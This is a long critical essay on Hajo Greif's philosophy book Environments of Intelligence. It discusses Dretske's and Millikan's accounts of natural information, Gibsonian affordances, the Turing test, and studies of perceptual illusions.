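# Hajo Greif's Environments of Intelligence: natural information, environments and artefacts

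## The book, its question and its reception

*Environments of Intelligence: From Natural Information to Artificial Interaction* is a monograph by the philosopher Hajo Greif, which Routledge published open access in 2017. It belongs mainly to the philosophy of mind but also discusses biology and the philosophy of technology at length. Greif asks what role the environment, and the information it provides, plays in cognition, and what role artefacts, the things people make, play in that. He thinks the second question arises from the first, at least for human beings, because people have relied on carvings, pictures, inscriptions and books for all of their history and much of their prehistory.

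Greif's book is about human intelligence, how environments shape it, and what some artefacts contribute to it. Because the title could be misread, he explains in the first lines of his preface that his subject is not intelligent machines that inhabit some environment, machine intelligence as researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) conceive of it, or environments that are themselves intelligent agents. By "intelligent environments" he means surroundings with built-in computers that respond to people.

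He also warns that he draws no clear line between perception and cognition, since he believes that nobody thinks without perceiving and acting in an environment. He relies on scientific theories of perception and evolution, so his arguments may fail if those theories are false. He happily accepts that risk as part of his naturalism, the view that philosophy has no vantage point outside the sciences from which to judge them.

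In Part I Greif defends an account of natural information, which is roughly a regular relation between two states of affairs that holds whether or not anyone interprets it. From this he develops the idea of an informational environment, made up of whatever an organism must keep track of to get by. In Part II he applies these ideas to the extended mind, pictures, robots, virtual worlds and augmented reality.

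### Simple creatures in complex surroundings

Greif opens with a 1969 remark by Herbert Simon, one of the pioneers of AI. Simon wrote that a man, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple, and that the apparent complexity of his behaviour largely reflects the complexity of his environment. Simon had first said this of ants and then provocatively applied it to human beings. He added that the human environment includes a "cocoon of information", stored in books and in long-term memory.

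Emphasizing the first half of Simon's remark makes human achievements look modest. Joseph Weizenbaum, an AI pioneer who became a critic of the field, read it this way in 1976 and objected that Simon had reduced human nature to formal processes and mechanical reactions. Greif emphasizes the second half. If the environment and its information are part of what makes human cognition possible, then cognition is as rich as the information around us and our ability to exploit it in perceiving and acting. People can also form representations that partly go beyond what the environment provides, but Greif thinks this ability evolved later and depends on the rest of cognition. Near the end of the book, he calls Simon's remark a counterfactual because it describes what people would be like if we could view them apart from their environments, which we cannot do.

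Simon's mention of the cocoon supports Greif's reading reasonably well. It also shows that the two men mean different things by "environment". Simon includes long-term memory, although it sits inside the head, so his "simple" system is much smaller than a person. Greif means the world outside the organism. Greif also admits that Simon never gave up the idea that cognition is computation, and that the comparison with ants leaves some room for Weizenbaum's worry.

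### Turing's game and the steam drill

In 1950 Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator in a separate room has to work out which of two players is the man and which the woman. He asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Greif agrees with the Turing scholars Jack Copeland, James Moor and Blay Whitby that this "imitation game" is not a test of whether machines can think, though many readers have taken it for one. He had already argued this in a 2012 conference paper, *Laws of Form and the Force of Function*, whose abstract is on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers.

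Greif points out that Turing's imitation game takes its name from a Victorian parlour game, and he ties it to Turing's 1936 paper on computability. The paper's idea was to break a finite, well-defined procedure down into routines so simple that a clerk with basic arithmetic, or a suitable machine, could follow them. Unlike older machines, such a machine could switch tasks by taking new instructions, with no change to its construction, and the same logical operations could run in physically different systems, whether a person or a machine. Philosophers call this second idea Turing machine functionalism. Greif reads the imitation game as a way to explore the range of tasks that can be broken down in this way.

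This fits well with Turing's comment that the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion. It fits less well with his statement, which Greif also quotes, that the questions about the game replace the original one, since a replacement would presumably serve some of the same purpose. Greif cares more about Turing's prediction that by the end of the twentieth century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Greif takes from it that computers would change our understanding of both thinking and machines, whether or not they matched human abilities. Nineteenth-century engineers had defined a machine by how it redirects motion or amplifies force.

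Greif borrows from the philosopher Keith Gunderson, who wrote about Turing's game in 1964, to explain why a machine that works quite unlike a brain should count as doing anything comparable. In the American ballad, the railway worker John Henry races a steam drill, wins, and dies of exhaustion, while the drill goes on digging tunnels. Gunderson remarked that this proved that digging tunnels does not take muscles, not that the drill had them.

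In 1848 the anatomist Richard Owen distinguished analogues from homologues. Analogues are traits that serve the same function in different species, regardless of their origin. Homologues are the same trait in different species, even if its function differs, and Charles Darwin explained them by common descent. Darwin's examples were the human hand, the mole's digging paw, the horse's leg, the porpoise's paddle and the bat's wing, which all have the same bones in the same relative positions. Eyes are an example of analogues. Vertebrates and many cephalopods, such as octopuses, evolved similar lensed eyes independently, while insects and other arthropods see with compound eyes of a quite different structure.

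Greif first uses the distinction against critics of AI, above all John Searle. He argues that a difference in how a machine works does not show that it cannot do the same job as a thinking person. Critics who require the same workings, and not just by coincidence, are requiring homology, which a machine lacks by definition because it shares no ancestor with us. He then uses the distinction against AI researchers, who until at least the 1990s wanted their systems to resemble human beings. If structure and function are independent, we can learn nothing about a machine's intellect from its human-like appearance or behaviour.

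Both arguments are a little weaker than Greif makes them sound. The first works only for well-defined tasks, as he says himself. Digging a tunnel is well defined, but whether thinking is well defined is a large part of the dispute. Searle also did not require a human structure. He allowed that a being made of other materials might think if it had the causal powers of a brain, and denied only that running a program is enough. The point about homology does not address that denial. The second argument is convincing about looks but much less so about behaviour, because Greif's own standard for sameness of function is accomplishing the task, which is behaviour.

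### Starting from the environment

In deciding what to look for instead of human-likeness, Greif takes his lead from two computer scientists who published influential articles in 1991. One of them, Rodney Brooks, built robots on the principle that a machine does not need a complete internal model of the world to act competently in it, and he thought such a model impossible to obtain anyway. His robots had to cope with unreliable sensors and changing surroundings at roughly the speed of an animal. He built them from the bottom up, out of fairly independent parts that each dealt with the world directly. Greif concludes that a researcher who wants to capture intelligent behaviour has to identify the specific links between variables in the organism and variables in the environment. Producing a lifelike copy of the behaviour is not enough, nor is studying the organism's insides alone.

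Mark Weiser coined the term "ubiquitous computing" for computers that disappear into everyday surroundings. He described offices where doors open only to people with the right badge, and where computers forward calls to whichever room a person is in and fill in diaries automatically. He wrote that none of this required a revolution in AI. Greif concedes that computers have not faded completely into the background, but he keeps Weiser's idea that a machine can matter to human thinking by changing the place where it happens.

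This puts Greif among the externalists, who hold that what goes on in a mind depends partly on things outside the head. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the name "active externalism" to the view that part of a cognitive process takes place in the surroundings as it happens. For example, when someone multiplies long numbers on paper, the paper holds the intermediate results, and most people could not finish the calculation without it. "4E cognition" is a later label for a family of such views, which describe cognition as embodied (it depends on the kind of body one has), embedded (it relies on structure in the surroundings), enactive (it arises through action) and extended (parts of it lie outside the organism). These claims differ a good deal in strength. One can accept that paper helps with arithmetic and still deny that the paper is part of anyone's mind.

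Greif's motto comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who wrote that reasoning happens in the world and not in one's head. He disagrees with most 4E theorists about information. Many of them follow Millikan in treating natural information as local and probabilistic, but Greif wants to rehabilitate the stricter notion Fred Dretske put forward in 1981. He also thinks that earlier contributors either considered only natural environments or took too narrow a view of artefacts.

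### Human nature and machines

In the last chapter Greif lists his main claims and asks what kind of claim each one is. He relies on the old distinction between analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, which depend on how the world is ("all bachelors are unhappy"). Only his definition of natural information, as a strictly regular relation between two conditions, counts as analytic. The other claims are at least partly empirical:

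- An organism's environment consists of the conditions that matter to its biological functions, and the organism may alter some of them.
- It therefore lives in an informational environment of its own.
- Its cognitive functions depend on the information available there, which may in turn depend on artefacts.
- Human nature is therefore neither immutable nor independent of artefacts.

Greif insists that this last claim is a contingent fact. He contrasts it with the German tradition of philosophical anthropology, whose members each looked for a permanent trait that defines humans. Arnold Gehlen, for instance, saw humans as incomplete animals who need artefacts and institutions to make up for what they lack. Greif replies that humans lack nothing once we count their artefacts. He also rejects the constructivist view that there is no human nature at all, which he considers just as metaphysical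 as the tradition it attacks.

In this chapter, Greif says that we can know his definition of information without consulting experience, but a few pages later he endorses a naturalism that casts doubt on all such knowledge. He notices the problem and asks whether the concept of information should lose its supposed independence from experience, as other concepts such as space have. He answers that organisms may have to track natural information before they can form any concept of space. That may well be true, but it concerns what organisms need and does not explain how we could know a definition without experience.

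The chapter ends by discussing machines. In 1998 Harry Collins and Martin Kusch distinguished actions that people can perform in many different ways, such as paying a bill in cash or by card, from actions with essentially one correct form, such as a golf swing. Recognising the first kind requires understanding society. They argued that machines can imitate only the second kind and so were unlikely to manage even an imitation of conversation. Language models now converse fluently. But Collins and Kusch also defined machines by this inability, so anything that overcame it would no longer count as a machine. Greif finds this definition intriguing because it at least avoids the fallacy that thinking is whatever machines cannot do. He proposes that we stop asking computers to think or simulate thinking and instead use them as "calibrating instruments", which help us adjust our idea of human thinking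 by changing how we are connected to our surroundings.

### Origin and reception

Greif wrote the manuscript between October 2011 and August 2014, mostly on a fellowship from the Austrian Science Fund at the Technical University of Munich. In late 2014 he submitted it at Klagenfurt as a thesis for habilitation, a senior qualification that follows the doctorate in Austria and some other European countries. He then revised it heavily. Chapter 7 closely matches his 2015 article *What is the extension of the extended mind?* in the journal *Synthese*. Routledge published the hardback in August 2017 and a paperback in July 2019.

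No academic journal appears to have reviewed the book. In a cover endorsement, Millikan calls it absorbing and wide-ranging, but she had commented on central parts of the draft. The most detailed outside assessment is Marek Pokropski's *Review of Dr. Hajo Greif's Academic Achievements in the Habilitation Process* (2025), a referee's report on whether Greif deserved a Polish habilitation. Greif had applied for the degree (*Wniosek*, 2024) after Polish authorities declined to recognise his Austrian one, and he submitted the book and four articles as evidence. Pokropski recommended that the procedure go ahead. He calls the project bold, original and impressively interdisciplinary, but is not fully convinced that Greif carried it out successfully.

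Greif wants to explain how intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, develops from natural information. Pokropski thinks Greif asserts this more than he justifies it, and objects that the book doesn't discuss enactivists such as Shaun Gallagher and Dan Hutto, who locate a basic form of intentionality in bodily engagement with the world. Pokropski also doubts that Greif can do without mental representation, because an account built on direct contact with the environment has trouble explaining mental imagery and other thinking about absent things. And when Greif says that some artefacts share a structure with what they inform us about, he may be relying on a kind of representation without admitting it.

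Pokropski's sharpest criticism concerns cognitive artefacts, the made things that support or extend human cognition by providing information. He thinks Greif's definition is both too broad, since electric light seems to qualify, and too narrow, since a mathematical graph corresponds to mathematical objects and not to anything in nature. The point about electric light is a good one. In chapter 1 Greif reserves the term for things whose main purpose is to provide information, not to alter physical conditions, and a lamp hardly fits that description. Pokropski also objects to the book's concentration on digital technology. Greif argues that digital devices modify our informational surroundings more profoundly and systematically than earlier inventions did, but Pokropski cites writing, the printing press, radio and photography as counterexamples. He also found parts of the book hard to follow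 because the chapters lack introductions and summaries, and he thinks the articles are much clearer.

Greif has since returned to several of the book's themes in other articles. *Affording Illusions?* (2019) takes up the difference between perceptual illusions and misperception, and argues that illusions can be useful. *Adaptation and its Analogues* (2021) is about whether the functions of language resemble biological functions, though Pokropski sees little connection there with informational environments. *Likeness-Making and the Evolution of Cognition* (2022) partly addresses the complaint about digital bias, since it is about geometric patterns that early humans engraved on shell and bone, perhaps as long as 500,000 years ago. Two other papers, in *Perspectives on Science* (2021) and *Minds and Machines* (2022), examine how AI models relate to the minds they supposedly model and how far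 users can understand these models, a subject Greif had largely avoided in the book.

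## Natural information: the frog, the bird tracks and the bacterium

When people talk about information, they usually assume a message with a sender. Greif needs a notion of information that doesn't require a sender, because animals were finding food and avoiding cliffs long before anyone sent a message. He still begins with a theory made for telecommunications engineers, because he wants to rescue the account of the philosopher Fred Dretske, who took his vocabulary from that theory.

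### Bits and what they leave out

In 1949 Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver published a mathematical theory of communication. They wanted to know how to get signals reliably through a noisy channel, and they measured information by how far an event narrows down the possibilities. An event with probability p yields log2(1/p) bits, so an event that was certain to happen yields none. If eight states are equally likely, finding out which one holds yields three bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single it out.

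Real channels lose some of the information the source produces (equivocation) and add material that did not come from it (noise). Senders make up for both with redundancy. If a channel loses half of the information at random, the sender has to produce at least twice as many bits.

The formula depends only on probabilities, not on what the signal is about. Learning which of eight burrows a fox is hiding in yields three bits, and so does learning which of eight trains is late. A signal can also have clear content and yield no bits. Greif's example is a signal that conditions at the source are unchanged, when they could not have changed. In 1952, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap tried to measure the content of sentences, with the odd result that a self-contradictory sentence, which they called "too informative to be true", carries the most information.

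### Dretske's definition

Dretske asked what a signal is about. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he said that a signal r carries the information that s is F if two conditions hold. The probability that s is F must be exactly 1 given r and what the receiver already knows, and less than 1 given the receiver's knowledge alone. The second condition excludes anything the receiver already knew.

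He added that some regularity, ultimately a law of nature, must connect the signal with the condition, so a perfect coincidence does not count, however long it lasts. The condition need not cause the signal. Two radios tuned to the same station carry information about each other although neither affects the other. Causation is not enough either, because a signal does not carry the information if something else could have produced it.

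So there is no such thing as false information. Dretske wanted this result because he was trying to explain knowledge, and he thought nobody could gain knowledge from information that was sometimes wrong. Greif is much less interested in knowledge, which he thinks most organisms do without most of the time. He keeps Dretske's lawful relation, which does not depend on a receiver.

### The frog and the lead pellets

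Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues, who studied frog vision, observed that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that isn't moving, but will leap at any insect-sized object that moves like an insect. In a normal pond, insects nearly always cause the pattern on the frog's retina that makes its tongue dart out, so Dretske would say that the pattern carries the information that an insect is there. If an experimenter tosses lead pellets past the frog, the same pattern appears and the frog snaps at the pellets. On Dretske's account, the frog has then received no information about insects, rather than false information, because the experimenter has tampered with the channel.

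This verdict depends on which cases we count. If we count the pond and the laboratory together, the probability of an insect, given the pattern, is below 1 even when the frog is looking at a real insect. Dretske gets a probability of 1 by leaving out the laboratory, and he needs a principled reason for doing so.

Many philosophers also want to say that the frog made a mistake. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain meaning and error by biological functions acquired through selection. Ruth Millikan, its best-known advocate, defines a trait's proper function as the effect that explains why organisms went on reproducing it. Frogs have their snapping mechanism because the pattern coincided with food often enough for ancestors with the mechanism to leave more offspring. Matching the pattern to food is therefore the mechanism's proper function, and each particular pattern has a derived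 function of matching whatever is in front of the frog. A trait keeps its function when it fails, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. The pellet therefore produces a pattern that is supposed to go with food but doesn't. Failures may even far outnumber successes, as long as the meals help the frog more than the wasted snaps harm it.

Dretske and Jerry Fodor think the meaning of the pattern depends on what it lawfully correlates with, while Millikan thinks it depends on what the pattern had to correspond to for the frog to benefit from it. I find Millikan's answer more convincing for the frog. The pattern correlates most reliably with small moving objects, and if that is all it means, the frog was right about the pellet. Dretske moved some way towards Millikan's view in 1986, when he explained misrepresentation by functions and admitted that an abnormal environment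 can prevent them from being performed. He still held that the underlying information is free of error.

Daniel Dennett thinks this dispute reflects a deeper one. If strict relations at the source make thoughts be about things, then it seems that a state is either about something or not. If selection is responsible, aboutness can emerge gradually, like a bird's wing from a dinosaur's arm. Fodor objected in 1996 that selection can only be directed at what is actual, whereas we can think about things that don't exist. Dennett replied that he had never credited selection with any aims, and that his point was that aims can arise from a process that has none. This rebuts the charge that he smuggled aims into evolution, but it doesn't explain how a mechanism selected for catching flies could have descendants that think about unicorns. Greif is clearly sympathetic to Dennett's gradualism but says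 little more about this.

### Two complaints and two alternatives

Greif sorts the objections to Dretske into two groups. Kenneth Sayre, among others, complained that Dretske misuses information theory. These critics argued that Shannon and Weaver asked how much gets through a channel, while Dretske asks what a signal is about, and that keeping the old terms hides the change of subject. Greif answers that the mathematical theory assumes a lawful dependence between source and signal, which is what Dretske wanted from it. But he grants that Dretske often fails to separate the probabilities that concern what a signal is about from those that concern how well it gets through. That concedes part of Sayre's point but does little damage to Greif's position, since he can drop the borrowed terms and keep the lawful relation.

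The more serious complaint, from Millikan and Brian Skyrms, is that Dretske's condition is too strict for real organisms. The signs animals live among often hold only in some places or only most of the time. Millikan therefore distinguishes two kinds of natural information. One kind rests on natural necessity and holds with a probability of 1 everywhere, but she thinks ordinary animals have access to little of it. The other is local and statistical, and rests on a history in which the sign and the thing it signifies have tended to occur together in some region. She adds that if animals did depend on a probability of 1, each signal would have to carry a mark of its own reliability. Greif reasonably replies that information about the state of a channel is separate and has to arrive by another channel. Often there isn't one, and the animal has to act without knowing whether the signal is reliable.

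Skyrms builds on the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and emits a signal, and a receiver acts on it. If both do better when the act suits the state, selection can establish a signalling system among creatures without minds. A signal's content is how it shifts probabilities. If two states are equally likely and a signal raises the probability of one to 0.9, the signal's content is a gain of log2(0.9/0.5), about 0.85 bits, for that state and a loss of about 2.3 bits for the other. Greif concentrates on how signals shift the receiver's behaviour, but Skyrms applies the same measure to states of the world. Either way, information comes in degrees and can mislead.

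Greif worries that the language of games suggests that information needs a sender. He thinks the basic case is an organism picking up information from its surroundings, and that signalling between animals came later and depends on this ability. This is a fairly mild objection to Skyrms, since Greif acknowledges that Skyrms doesn't require senders or receivers to have any mental life.

### Five conditions

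Greif wants to keep Dretske's strictness and still allow for the untidy conditions that Millikan describes. He tries to do so with five numbered conditions, which in plain words are roughly these:

- **NI-1, invariance.** Information exists where conditions at a source, and changes in them, go with detectable conditions and changes elsewhere according to one strict natural regularity.
- **NI-2, reference class.** The probability that a signal goes with a condition depends on the set of cases over which we count. The set may include every possible case, only those in some region and period, or a mixture of good and bad signals that the receiver can't tell apart.
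- **NI-3, receiver.** Which set is the right one depends on the receiver's situation, purposes, constitution and abilities.
- **NI-4, detectability.** The receiver must be able to tell the signals apart, the difference must matter to it, the signals must stay detectable over time, and mistakes must stay below the level at which they defeat its purposes.
- **NI-5, domain.** A kind of signal may go with its source only within a certain domain, whose edges depend on facts such as where a species lives. The receiver must be able to follow the signals inside the domain, but it need not know where the domain ends.

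NI-1 describes what is in the environment, while the other conditions describe what an organism can get from it. Greif illustrates the difference with an invented disease, "u-fever", which gives only some patients a rash. If nothing else causes the rash, a physician who sees it can be sure of the diagnosis, although a patient without the rash may still have u-fever. If another illness causes the same rash, the rash alone is not enough for a diagnosis.

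Under NI-4, the acceptable number of mistakes depends on their consequences. An animal that would die from its first error needs something close to Dretske's probability of 1, while another may live comfortably with 95% false alarms. If a predator's prey has many lookalikes that are harmless but not nourishing, the predator may do better by catching everything that looks like prey than by evolving sharper eyes.

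Gilbert Harman pointed out in 1983 that such probabilities depend on the set of cases one counts, and Dretske did not dispute it. A fair coin lands heads with a probability of about 0.5 over a long series of tosses, but the probability is 1 if we count only a single toss that we have just watched land heads. Dretske's condition may therefore exclude nothing, because we can always shrink the set until the condition holds. The demand for a lawful link is supposed to stop us from doing that. Whether it succeeds depends on which law we have in mind, and for animal tracks the law is hard to identify.

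### Quail and pheasants

The example of the tracks comes from Dretske, and Millikan used it to argue against him. In a version with invented numbers, quail leave 90 tracks of a certain shape each week in a wood where no other animal makes such tracks. The probability that a quail made any given track is 90/90, or 1. Then pheasants move in and add 10 identical tracks a week. The probability falls to 90/100, or 0.9, although the quail's feet and the mud have not changed. If we also count a neighbouring wood with 100 quail tracks and no pheasants, the probability is 190/200, or 0.95.

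By Dretske's definition, the tracks in the first wood stopped carrying information about quail when the pheasants arrived. At most they carry the information that a quail or a pheasant has passed, and Fodor thought such either-or contents were a grave problem for evolutionary theories of meaning. Millikan can say that the tracks still carry local information about quail. Greif answers that the relevant regularities now include the movements of both species, and that how much this matters depends on who is using the tracks. A hunter who would eat either bird has lost nothing, because for that hunter quail and pheasants form what Millikan calls a practical kind, but someone counting quail needs another sign.

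The two woods also show how a domain differs from a reference class. A reference class can be any set of woods we choose to count over, but a domain such as the quail's range is a natural unit with a reason for its borders. Millikan sometimes describes a domain as the set of cases that have occurred so far. Greif objects that a list of past coincidences contains no rule for the next track, and he prefers to think of a domain as the range of cases for which a rule holds, as in mathematics. He can't leave history out entirely, because where a population has lived and bred is part of what makes the rule hold.

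Regions, as well as populations, can mark out domains. A large circling shadow is a sign of an Andean condor in the Andes and of a California condor in the American West. Following one particular condor requires further information, such as a numbered tag.

Greif notices a difficulty here but does not, I think, resolve it. Even before the pheasants arrived, no law of nature kept them out. Physical laws determine what print a given foot leaves in given mud, and that relation is as strict as NI-1 requires. But the person in the wood needs to reason in the other direction, from the print to the bird, and that inference always depended on which birds lived nearby.

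### A bacterium in the wrong hemisphere

Dretske's example of the magnetic bacterium suits Greif better. Some marine bacteria need the low-oxygen water found at greater depths. According to Dretske, they cannot sense oxygen. They contain magnetic particles that line up with the Earth's magnetic field, and they swim in the direction the particles point. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards magnetic north, so a bacterium that swims north also swims down, away from the oxygen. Southern bacteria have the opposite polarity and swim down by heading south.

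A northern bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere still swims towards magnetic north, because its magnetic particles line up with the field as before. But magnetic north is now up, so the bacterium swims into the oxygen-rich water near the surface. Away from the equator, the relation between field and depth is lawful in both hemispheres, but the probability that a bacterium swimming north is heading for deeper water is 1 in the northern hemisphere and 0 in the southern. The signal's domain is the hemisphere, and the bacterium cannot detect that it has left it.

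The case also raises the dispute about source and user again. If the particles only indicate magnetic north, they are working perfectly, even though the result is bad for the bacterium. On Millikan's view, the signal is now wrong, because the bacterium's ancestors needed it to correspond to water that is low in oxygen. The example simplifies the biology, however. Microbiologists have since found that many magnetic bacteria sense oxygen and use the field mainly to narrow their search to a line. Such a bacterium would have a second channel and might be able to correct the error.

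### The bird and the window

Rob Withagen and Anthony Chemero argued in 2009 that evolution seldom gives animals perfect contact with their surroundings. They think this contact comes in degrees, so we should accept a less strict notion of information. Greif has a particular reason to resist this notion, because he wants to combine Dretske's account with the psychologist James Gibson's, which held that the light reaching the eye specifies the surroundings.

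Greif replies with the example of a bird and a pane of glass. For millions of years, a certain pattern of light was enough to show a bird that its flight path was open. Then people invented windows, and the same pattern sometimes went with a solid obstacle. Greif says that windows did not compromise the pattern itself, but the bird can no longer rely on it alone. Among the cases the bird now meets, the probability of an open path given the pattern is below 1. In *Affording Illusions?* (2019), Greif defends the same position and attributes the limitation to what organisms can pick up.

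He is right that the optics did not change. But transparent solids were always physically possible, so no law of optics ever connected that pattern of light with an open path. The pattern lawfully indicates only that nothing opaque is in the way. Birds could treat it as a sign of an open path because their world contained no windows. The uncertainty has therefore moved to the gap between what the light strictly indicates and what the bird needs to find out, even though the bird's eyes are working perfectly well.

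Moving it there lets us distinguish a bird with damaged eyes from a healthy bird in a city of glass. It also prevents every faint correlation from counting as information. Greif fears the notion would be worthless if they all did. But the move counts against Millikan less than he suggests. She already accepts that strict information exists and says only that animals can seldom use it, and he agrees that full specificity "seldom occurs" in natural perception. Greif also argues that without some strict regularities, environments would be too unpredictable for an animal to keep track of anything. That is plausible, but I don't see why Millikan would have to deny it.

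Much of Greif's disagreement with Withagen and Chemero is about what to call information. Both sides can agree on how often birds hit windows, so counting collisions would not settle it. Greif also uses the term inconsistently. Under NI-5, a signal within its domain may accompany its source with any probability above 0, but in the 2019 article Greif writes that there is no information unless the relation is unequivocal.

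Late in chapter 4, he also weakens the claim that uncertainty arises only on the user's side. Species have no sharp boundaries, either where a new one branches off or between a species and a mere variety, so a track may come from a bird that is neither clearly a quail nor clearly something else. Better senses would not help the observer in such cases, and Greif accepts that some of the ambiguity may then lie at the source.

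## Perception and environments: stairs, dams and territories

Even when light is regular, a bird may not be able to tell from it whether its path is open. Psychologists disagree about how animals use light to find out what they need to know. Greif compares the views of David Marr and James Gibson, whose main books appeared in 1982 and 1979 respectively, and sides with Gibson.

### Computing a scene or picking it up

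Marr, who helped to found computational neuroscience, started from the image on the retina, which he regarded as only a pattern of light intensities. In his theory the visual system first uses sharp changes in intensity to sketch edges and boundaries. From these it works out surfaces, textures and apparent motion, and finally builds a three-dimensional description of objects. People see consciously only at this last stage. The system has to infer a great deal, because different scenes can produce the same image. A small object nearby may look just like a large one far away, a problem George Berkeley raised in 1709. Marr also thought one could describe the steps of the calculation without saying what carries them out, so a machine might follow them too.

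Gibson denied that perception involves any such processing. He pointed out that animals with compound eyes have no retinal image, yet steer quite accurately. He also noted that a brightly lit room full of fog stimulates the eye strongly but provides no information. He concluded that information lies in the structure of the light around an animal and in how that structure changes as the animal moves. Some features of this structure stay constant, as the ratios between the sides of a rectangle do when we enlarge it. Gibson called these features invariants and thought that animals detect them directly, without an internal model. A photograph and a real room may produce the same image on a motionless eye, but a viewer who moves around will soon notice the difference.

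Gibson thought that animals perceive, above all, affordances, which are what an object offers a given animal. A piece of fruit may afford eating, burrowing, throwing or being poisoned. Gibson wrote that an affordance is neither an objective nor a subjective property, "or it is both if you like". Greif makes sense of this by treating affordances as relations. In an example he borrows from Anthony Chemero, John is taller than Sally, but John has no extra property of being-taller-than-Sally. Similarly, a cliff affords falling off to a large mammal but not to an ant. Greif argues that if affordances were simply properties of objects, the world would contain ready-made values for every possible perceiver, some of which would contradict each other.

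This argument is not very strong. Michael Turvey, another ecological psychologist, takes affordances to be dispositions, like the solubility of sugar. A cliff can be disposed to harm cows and not ants without contradiction, and there would be as many relations as dispositions. A better reason for Greif's view is that an affordance can vanish when only the animal changes. If a man breaks his leg, a staircase may stop being climbable for him although the stairs have not changed.

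Warren's *Perceiving affordances* (1984) reports three well-known experiments on this question, in which he varied the height of stairs relative to people's leg length. Tall people judged higher steps climbable than short people did, but both groups' limits were at about the same ratio of step height to leg length, which a biomechanical model predicted. OUHSC's *Climbability*, a web page from the University of Oklahoma's health sciences centre, gives the ratio as 88 percent, though it describes the task as judging whether one could sit on a surface. Leg length here means standing height minus sitting height. Someone with 80-centimetre legs would therefore judge steps climbable up to about 70 centimetres, and someone with 100-centimetre legs up to 88. Warren also measured the energy people used in climbing, and found that the step height requiring the least energy predicted the height they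 preferred by sight.

He called a measure scaled to the body intrinsic, and a measure in centimetres extrinsic. Greif needs this distinction to show how information can be objective and still relative to an organism. The ratio of step height to leg length is a fact that holds whether or not the climber is paying attention. Later researchers added variables such as strength and flexibility, which matter especially in older people, but those are also facts about bodies. However, the experiments do not decide between Gibson and Marr, because a visual system that first calculated the height of a step and then compared it with a stored leg length would produce the same judgements.

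### Illusions that do no harm

Gibson's critics thought he could not explain error. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, complained that his theory risked becoming empty. If anything can be an invariant, we can explain how people recognize shoes by saying that they pick up the property of being a shoe.

They also posed a dilemma, which arises when someone takes a poisonous mushroom to be edible. If people can directly perceive only what is really there, she did not directly perceive that the mushroom was edible, and Gibson needs another account of her mistake. If direct perception can be wrong, he has to explain how it went wrong. He can't say that she picked up the mushroom's apparent edibility, because the mushroom really does look edible, so picking that up would not be an error. She would have to infer from its look that it is edible, and Gibson wanted to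 do without inferences.

Gibson's followers often answered that a perceiver who makes a mistake has failed to pick up all the relevant information. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that light which fails to alert a bird to a window may be enough to alert a person, and that the obvious explanation is that people know more about windows. Turvey, Shaw and colleagues responded that information, in Gibson's sense, specifies real possibilities, so if the mushroom isn't edible, there was no information that it was. Greif largely agrees, which fits his verdict on the frog and the lead pellets. But this response only identifies what was missing, without explaining why the perceiver ate the mushroom.

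Greif's own contribution is to separate illusion from misperception, following the philosopher David Armstrong. Someone who mistakes a plastic tomato for a real one has misperceived it, although she is right that it is red and round. Someone who sees a real tomato as square and purple has an illusion or a hallucination. Likewise, a climber who thinks she can manage a step and can't has misperceived an affordance. If she is wrong about its height in centimetres but right about whether she can climb it, her illusion does no harm. Favela and Chemero go further and question whether "illusion" has any clear meaning within ecological psychology.

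Some illusions may be useful. A grey patch looks darker against a bright background than against a dark one, although it reflects the same amount of light. The neuroscientist Dale Purves and his colleagues think that how bright something looks depends on how often people and their ancestors met that pattern of light in various settings, and on which responses succeeded there. They compare what people see with databases of images from natural scenes. On their view, nobody perceives the measured intensity of light, so nobody can misperceive it. Greif suggests that exaggerated brightness might help people recognize things in poor light, or might be a harmless by-product of another useful mechanism. Both ideas are plausible, but he has no measurements to support either.

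Greif sees two limits to Purves's theory. It mostly explains why one thing looks different in different settings, not why different things can look the same, which was Berkeley's problem. It also deals with isolated qualities such as brightness and length, while animals usually meet whole objects that they can approach, touch and inspect from several sides. The first limit is particularly damaging here because the mushroom, the pellet and the window all look like something else, so the theory can hardly help Greif with the errors that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

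The evidence for a useful illusion is better for weight. When people lift two objects that weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier. Zhu and Bingham (2011), in *Human readiness to throw*, asked whether this is related to how people choose things to throw. They gave 12 adults 48 balls, in six sizes from about 2.5 to 15 centimetres across, with eight weights in each size. For each size, the participants hefted the balls and picked the three they thought they could throw farthest. They then received a comparison ball, which was one they had chosen for throwing in either the smallest or the largest size. Without knowing this, they picked the balls of other sizes that felt equally heavy.

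In both tasks people picked heavier balls as the size went up, and the two sets of choices nearly matched. When Zhu and Bingham plotted the logarithms of the chosen weights against each other, the average slope was 0.99 and the intercept −0.03, where a perfect match would give 1 and 0. People apparently look for one particular feeling of heaviness, and because of the illusion this leads them to heavier balls in larger sizes. This works well for throwing, because in earlier experiments the balls people preferred were the ones they threw farthest. Unskilled throwers could pick out the best balls only after a month of practice.

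Zhu and Bingham conclude that the illusion is not a misperception but reflects a readiness to learn long-distance throwing, which helped humans survive the ice ages. Their experiment supports the claim that the illusion is useful much better than it supports this account of its origin, since people might choose objects to throw by how heavy they feel, whatever causes that feeling. *Size Matters*, a paper in *PLOS ONE*, describes a common rival explanation, in which lifters expect the larger object to weigh more and the illusion is a contrast with that expectation. Zhu and Bingham themselves cite an experiment in which long training with heavy small objects and light large ones reversed the illusion. Against the rival explanation, they note that children of 18 months already have the illusion and that knowing the true weights does not remove it. The illusion's origin matters to Greif because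 he thinks an illusion has an adaptive function only if its past success helps to explain why people still have it.

Greif also claims that illusions of this kind preserve information. An observer who knew the conditions and the function of the illusion could work out a thing's measured properties from how it looks or feels. But the same is true of any mistake regular enough to have a formula. A good illusion differs from a regular mistake because it helps the organism, and this brings Greif rather close to Millikan's account of the frog.

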